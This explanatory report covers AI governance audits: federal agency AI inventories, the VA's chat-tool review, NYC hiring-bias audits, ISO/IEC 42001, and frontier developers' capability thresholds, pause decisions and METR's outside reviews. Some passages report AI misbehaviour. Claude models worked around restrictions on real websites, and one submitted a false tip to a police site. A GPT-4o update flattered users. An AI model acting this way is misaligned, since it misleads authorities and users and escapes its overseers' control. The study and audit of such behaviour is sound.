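The department had appointed a chief AI officer, written a compliance plan, released an AI strategy and published an inventory, all of which M-25-21, the White House memo on federal AI, required. But it had not updated its internal policies to cover AI or put the minimum safeguards for high-impact uses in place. An outsider who looked only for published documents might still have rated the department quite highly.

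A missing authorisation means that no senior official had formally reviewed and accepted the system's risks, but it doesn't prove that the system was insecure. The inspectors warned that data breaches could follow but did not report any. The inventory they used was more than a year old when they published, because the department did not release the next one until January 2026.

The department accepted all four recommendations. It promised to introduce a checklist for technology purchases by 30 June 2026, on which staff must confirm that any AI is in the inventory and that somebody has assessed its impact. The checklist should catch new purchases, but it won't catch a tool that an employee builds or an AI feature that arrives in an update to software the department already owns. The department said that by the end of 2026 it would have a separate process for finding AI added to authorised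 systems.

GAO found that much of the information in the IRS's AI inventory was poor, with at least one fault in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, which will make it hard to judge later whether any of them has failed. Nearly a tenth had no status or life-cycle stage listed. One entry covered a tool that the IRS had built to select tax returns for research and that two other units now used to choose taxpayers to audit. GAO wanted separate entries because the risks could differ. The IRS disagreed, saying that all three units had a similar goal.

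Staff cuts explain some of this. The IRS reviewed each entry for quality in 2024 but suspended the reviews in early 2025, after its AI governance team shrank. Officials then accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, because they considered a partial entry better than none. That is a reasonable choice for a team that can't both list every system and check every entry, since an examiner can follow up on a system only if she knows it exists.

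The clearest failure of audit readiness was at the SBA. In 2024 it had an internal list of 21 AI uses and promised on its website to publish an inventory by December, but it never did. When GAO asked why, officials couldn't explain. They also didn't know whether the agency had sent its list to the White House or whether any policy had governed the process. Nobody had documented the decisions, and the staff responsible had left, so the agency couldn't show whether it had a good reason for not publishing.

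The SBA's first AI inventory, published in March 2026, gave 2025 operational dates for seven uses, although officials told GAO that all seven were in early development and had no end users. A bill in the U.S. Congress would require the SBA to carry out GAO's recommendations and to submit a plan within 45 days of the bill becoming law.

### A safety database with no mention of AI

An agency can list a tool without being able to trace how people use it. Staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large public health system, may use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, with patient information. The VA had not classed either as high-impact. Its AI leaders told inspectors that the tools were like search engines and that users were responsible for checking the results.

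The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) checked this description against what staff were doing by examining 135 prompts that employees had shared with one another in an internal app. The inspectors judged 79 to be clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising patients' care. The VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, a specialised tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes. It had classed that tool as high-impact and applied the full set of safeguards, but staff were using the chat tools for much the same work without those safeguards. The shared prompts can't show how common this was, because employees may share clinical prompts more or less often than other prompts, and the VA had no way to measure clinical use.

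Next the inspectors searched the system in which staff report medical errors and near misses. It receives about 180,000 reports a year, and none mentioned AI. But the reporting form had no AI category, the VA had no way of marking which records AI had helped to write, and staff might file an AI error under its result, such as a missed diagnosis. The search would probably have found few or no reports even if the chat tools were harmful, so it provides almost no evidence about their safety.

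The inspectors cited an outside study of AI-written clinical documentation that found invented content at a rate of 1.5%, with 44% of it serious enough to potentially affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. They didn't measure how often the tools made mistakes in VA notes, so the VA's own rate could be higher or lower.

The inspectors issued a warning in January 2026, before finishing their review, and the VA responded by adding a patient-safety representative to one of its AI committees. It also plans to add an AI category to the reporting form and has set a target of April 2027 for completing the inspectors' recommendations.

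The VA Office of Inspector General itself used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and documents, and checked the output against the originals. It didn't consider this a high-impact use, because AI was not the principal basis for its decisions. It disclosed the use in an appendix, but VA doctors who drafted notes with the same tool had no standard way to disclose that they had done so.

### New York City's bias audits

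Local Law 144, which took effect in New York City in July 2023, applies to private employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must test each tool every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. By a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the city's law, though it might be sued under other laws.

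In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this description. An employer without a published audit may also not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those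 that don't.

The published audits looked good, with nearly all the ratios above 0.8. That could be because the tools were fair, or because employers with worse results didn't publish them. The fines for not publishing come to at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost a large employer far more.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) assembled 116 bias audits that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024. Assembling them took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection. Some organisations had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so anyone who hadn't saved the old one could no longer compare the two.

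Many applicants also don't state their race or sex, and leaving them out of an audit can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants leave the question blank, and the tool advances 10 of them. If all 50 were women, the women's rate would be 55 out of 150, or 37%, and the ratio would be 0.73. When Gerchick and colleagues accounted for missing data in the audits, they found that tools' ratios could often fall below 0.8. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let auditors, or whoever sets their standards, decide how they access a tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it.

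New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law was also weak. The New York State Comptroller audited it in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find violations, but when state auditors placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

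The state auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 published bias audits. The department had identified one problem, while the state auditors identified at least 17 potential problems. Some of these may not be violations, but the difference is too large for a few borderline cases to explain. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews but hadn't used it, and it hadn't consulted the city's technology office. Without the repeat review, the department's results would have suggested that employers were following the law.

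The department agreed to most of the recommendations. DLA Piper expects more investigations and possibly higher penalties.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Many organisations point to a certificate as evidence that they govern AI well. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation manages its AI. Among other things, the organisation must assess how its AI could affect people, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong.

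An organisation gets its certificate from a certification company it hires, not from the standards body. The audit usually has two stages. The auditors first read the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the system in practice. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

This makes a certificate better evidence than a policy, since outsiders have tested whether people follow the policy. But the organisation decides which parts of its business the certificate covers. The vendor of the benefits agency's fraud tool could hold one for the office that develops its software, but that certificate would not cover how the agency's case handlers use the rankings. The organisation also selects its controls. The standard lists 38 in an annex, and the organisation must explain in a "statement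 of applicability" which ones it uses and why it leaves out any others. An outsider should ask for that statement, the certificate's scope, and the faults the auditors found.

The standard sets no maximum error rate. An organisation can hold a certificate while running a tool that is wrong 30% of the time, as long as it has assessed the risk and followed its own process for handling that risk. A certificate also does not prove that the organisation complies with the EU's AI Act or that its inventory is complete. Auditors work from samples, so the arithmetic above applies to them as well.

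### Does readiness reward paperwork?

Critics of audits can find plenty of support in these cases. An organisation with good records could satisfy many examiners without improving any of its decisions. New York employers paid for bias audits that no tool could fail, and the USDA published a strategy on time while most of its AI lacked security approval. Several of the promised remedies are further documents, including a template, a checklist and revised policies.

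The examiners who found the most ran their own checks as well as reading what they were given. They compared lists, phoned a hotline, searched a safety database and repeated somebody else's review. In these cases the paperwork was missing or wrong because nobody had done the work, or because the people doing it didn't know about the system. Tidier files would not have fixed the misrouted calls, and the IRS would not have learned from a better-written AI strategy that ID.me was using AI.

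The objection is stronger for results. The federal auditors and inspectors looked at inventories, approvals and reporting systems, but they did not run the AI tools to see how often the tools were wrong. An agency could therefore fix every fault the auditors and inspectors listed and still have a tool that makes bad recommendations. The New York audits measured the tools' outputs, but only for differences between groups, so a tool that rejected good candidates of every race and sex at the same rate would have had an excellent ratio.

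An examiner can close part of this gap by re-performing decisions as well as checks, provided the agency kept the files. At the benefits agency, a second handler would need about 30 hours to judge 59 randomly chosen files afresh. If at least 5% of the agency's decisions are wrong and the handler recognises every wrong decision she reviews, she has at least a 95% chance of finding one.

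## Pause criteria and outside checks at frontier AI developers

The benefits agency can look back at last month's investigations to see whether its fraud ranking still works. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have to decide whether to continue with a new model before anyone has used it. The harms they fear most, such as a pandemic started with the model's help, would be too large to let happen and then learn from. For these developers, a pause means delaying a model's training or release. Since they can't wait for an error rate to cross a limit, they base their precautions on what a model can do.

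### How capability thresholds work

A capability threshold is a written description of an ability that would make a model dangerous without stronger precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower of these if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The third covers AI systems with so much responsibility and access that they could plausibly carry out sabotage, and the fourth covers AI that automates research. Anthropic currently tests only for the AI research threshold, partly because faster AI progress could bring the other dangers sooner.

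Models reach the research threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

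Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Because progress compounds, this squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, the gain would be 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still only triples, the algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' improvement in one.

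OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies. The table compares how the three companies treat AI that speeds up AI research, using OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Twice the earlier rate of progress, observed or expected | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, or a superhuman AI researcher | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates because of a model |
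| Who decides | Company leaders, including a "responsible scaling officer" | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | An internal governance body |
| What should follow | Work on security, logging and testing, and an outside review | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A written safety case, which the governance body must accept before release or large-scale internal use |

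OpenAI's rule for this threshold is the only one of the three that specifies a halt, but only a fivefold acceleration or a superhuman AI researcher would trigger it. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without safeguards.

These thresholds are vaguer than the benefits agency's trigger, which fixed a measure, a minimum sample and a deadline. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is understandable, since a test written two years ahead may be far too easy by the time a model takes it, but it leaves the people who apply the threshold a lot of discretion.

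The companies can also rewrite their own policies. Under Anthropic's 2025 version, the board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some board members. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. In August, it published its *Risk Report* (2026), whose contents page lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Outsiders should therefore compare a company's conduct with the version in force at the time.

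### What the law adds

These policies began as voluntary promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. They may not make false or misleading statements about whether they are complying. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company of that size.

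SB 53 doesn't require the framework to include a pause. A developer could delete its only pause rule, publish its reasons within a month and still comply with the law. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so anyone who wants to know what the company must do by law, rather than what it says it plans to do, needs to read both documents.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which describes one way to comply. Signatories write down criteria for acceptable risk and commit to develop, release or use a model only if it meets them. This is close to a pause rule, although each company sets its own criteria. The Commission's AI Office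 gets the full framework, but the public may see only a summary.

### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's policy used to contain a pause rule. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models outgrow its safety procedures. Version 3.0 dropped the rule on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the new version kept what had worked and made the company's decisions more transparent.

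Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, Anthropic argues, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow some of those recommendations only when it is confident that the other relevant developers are following them too.

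The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. The reply that Anthropic always called the policy a living document is correct, but it supports much of the critics' point, because a rule does little to constrain a company that can delete it when it becomes burdensome.

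Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, having to pause alone, "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew the rule before the rule had put it at any disadvantage, and nobody will find out whether it would have complied. Outsiders also can no longer check the company's actions against that promise.

### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations of its models.

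In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's suspension of internet access was a real pause because it covered every internal evaluation, not only the ones that had gone wrong, and presumably made some tests less realistic or impossible to run. It also appears to have been discretionary, since the scaling policy deals with catastrophic risks and a false tip that landed in a spam folder falls far below its thresholds. An outsider would want to know what has to change before Anthropic restores access.

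The two-month delay is more worrying than the tip. Anthropic's August risk report has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, including a section on monitoring during training and evaluations. Either the monitoring missed the tip for weeks, or it raised an alarm and somebody took weeks to report it. A missed tip calls for better detection, while slow reporting calls for a named person with a deadline. Dated log entries would show which of these happened.

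SB 53 probably would not have made developers report sooner. It gives them 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state, but it defines such incidents mostly as those involving deaths, injuries or a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic has a plan that could shorten such delays. It intends to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development work and uses AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models. These logs would be a frontier developer's version of a central record of overrides and review decisions. A good way to measure whether the system works would be to plant a fake incident and count the days until somebody reports it. The evaluator METR already lists similar exercises, in which it red-teamed, or deliberately tried to defeat, the systems that Anthropic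 and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents.

### Twice as fast, or nearly

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

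The public sentence was defensible because 1.97 is below 2, but it presented a close result as a plain no. METR thought that describing the result as roughly two would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

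METR carried out this review as part of a larger investigation at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, which also produced METR's own estimate of the acceleration. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR interviewed roughly 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times.

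The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this judgment subjective and uncertain.

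Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The two figures are compatible. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling overall progress without extra computing power requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises the figure towards ten.

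An estimate of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of a limit of 2, so whether Anthropic must act depends on how the limit is applied. If it had to act when its central estimate reached 2, it would not have to act yet, because that estimate is just below the limit at 1.9. If it had to act as soon as it couldn't rule out a doubling, it would already have had to act. If it could wait until it was sure of a doubling, it could wait longer. A better rule would state in advance which of these standards applies.

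Cotra notes that in early November Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, gave her own opinion that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

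This is the clearest case in 2026 of Anthropic applying a criterion it had written beforehand. Under the July policy, an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one, and acting on a forecast is sensible when the danger may grow quickly. It is less clear what prompted the announcement, because Anthropic may have been responding to outside pressure. It had the right to redact METR's report before publication, so it presumably knew the findings in advance, and misleading investors in an S-1 can have serious legal consequences. Dated minutes showing that Anthropic's staff reached the same conclusion before METR did would be much better evidence that its internal process worked.

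Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Besides the central logs, the policy lists ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behavior, stronger internal attacks on its safeguards, and risk reports that at least one impartial outside expert has reviewed.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the essay followed one in September that called for a slowdown in AI development. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and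 the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard than it had at the time, so the standard was hardly older than the delay it caused. The passage names the two areas that needed work but gives no test that the company must pass before training begins. The delay looks discretionary. It could still be sincere and useful, but nobody outside can tell whether Anthropic will have met its standard in January or just reached the end of the six weeks.

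Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) cites a median estimate of only two to three days' delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, based on a forecasting model from his group, the AI Futures Project. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

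Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei is counting what Anthropic gives up relative to its competitors and Lifland is counting how much time the world gains. Neither figure measures whether the weights are now harder to steal.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up while AI research accelerated, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends as law, the estimated delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

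The waiting period is easier to audit than the training delay. An examiner needs only the logged dates when the model was ready and when somebody first used it for capabilities research. For the training delay, she would have to rule out other explanations, such as a shortage of chips. She could ask whether the computers were ready in November and whether staff moved to safety work. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, reads the essay as announcing that a significant number of researchers made that move, which staffing records could confirm.

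Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He gives no measurable condition for stopping, since only the company's leaders can say what they believe. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China.

### What METR could see and publish

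Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's threshold comes from METR, so METR's terms of access matter. In its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. A staff survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the conclusion partly because of later evidence, including its own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists nonpublic material it had access to, including an internal review of the report, some results of internal monitoring and details of the survey.

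Anthropic's control over METR's write-ups varied. METR (2026) wrote the first draft of a summary of its pre-release tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic could then edit. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication.

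| METR's work, with date of publication | What METR had access to | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one staff interview, and the model itself for ten working days | Could review and edit; METR approved the final text |
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact; it made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after its comments |
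| Assessment of research acceleration, 5 November | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks, but no use of unreleased models | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had, and whether findings depended on it |

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR is somewhat less independent than the comparison suggests, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR voluntarily and could decline individual requests during the acceleration study. METR took no payment for that study, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it still needs the company's goodwill to do the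 next one.

One reason to trust METR anyway is its unwelcome November findings, which are better evidence of independence than any clause in an agreement. METR publicly disagreed with the most sensitive number in Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic let the disagreement stand.

### What a redacted report lets a reader check

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa.

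METR published the index results, so other researchers can still debate the 1.9 figure. It also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, which shows where the gaps are. But outsiders can't check the reasons behind the 80% estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers also can't check METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

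Scores from Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to argue that the company made a single jump in the spring with a model called Mythos and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz explains that one could make that argument from the public models alone, so someone who watched only product launches could have drawn the wrong conclusion from accurate data.

The redactions are weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, since a company with valuable research secrets would make them as readily as one with something to hide. But they make readers depend on METR's judgment, in METR's words, "much more than would be ideal".

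It would help to have a second reader for the full report. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see it and supports a call to subpoena Anthropic. An easier precaution would be for METR to give a regulator a digital fingerprint of the unredacted version now. If Anthropic released the text in 2028, when its secrets were out of date, anyone could confirm that it hadn't changed.

Delay also limits what readers can know about current models. The August risk report assessed models as they stood on 15 July, and METR's correction appeared 16 weeks later. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old rate, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in about 32.

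### Evidence from other developers

OpenAI made its own arrangement in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Four organisations are harder to capture than one, and they can disagree with each other in public. But a problem outside all four scopes may go unexamined, so the scopes are worth reading alongside the reports.

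Less evidence is available about other companies. METR's website lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in pilot risk assessments. It also links to METR's brief investigation of how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pilots and a single investigation can reveal faults, but they provide little basis for ranking developers' oversight.

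Withdrawing a recent release because it behaves badly is better evidence about oversight than retiring an old model, which frontier developers routinely do because newer ones are better or cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of its GPT-4o model a few days after an update had made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company launched the update anyway because its measurements and a trial with users looked good. It had no written rule that such doubts should block a launch, and it promised to treat them as grounds for blocking one in future. An outsider could ask OpenAI for a dated list of the launches it has blocked since.
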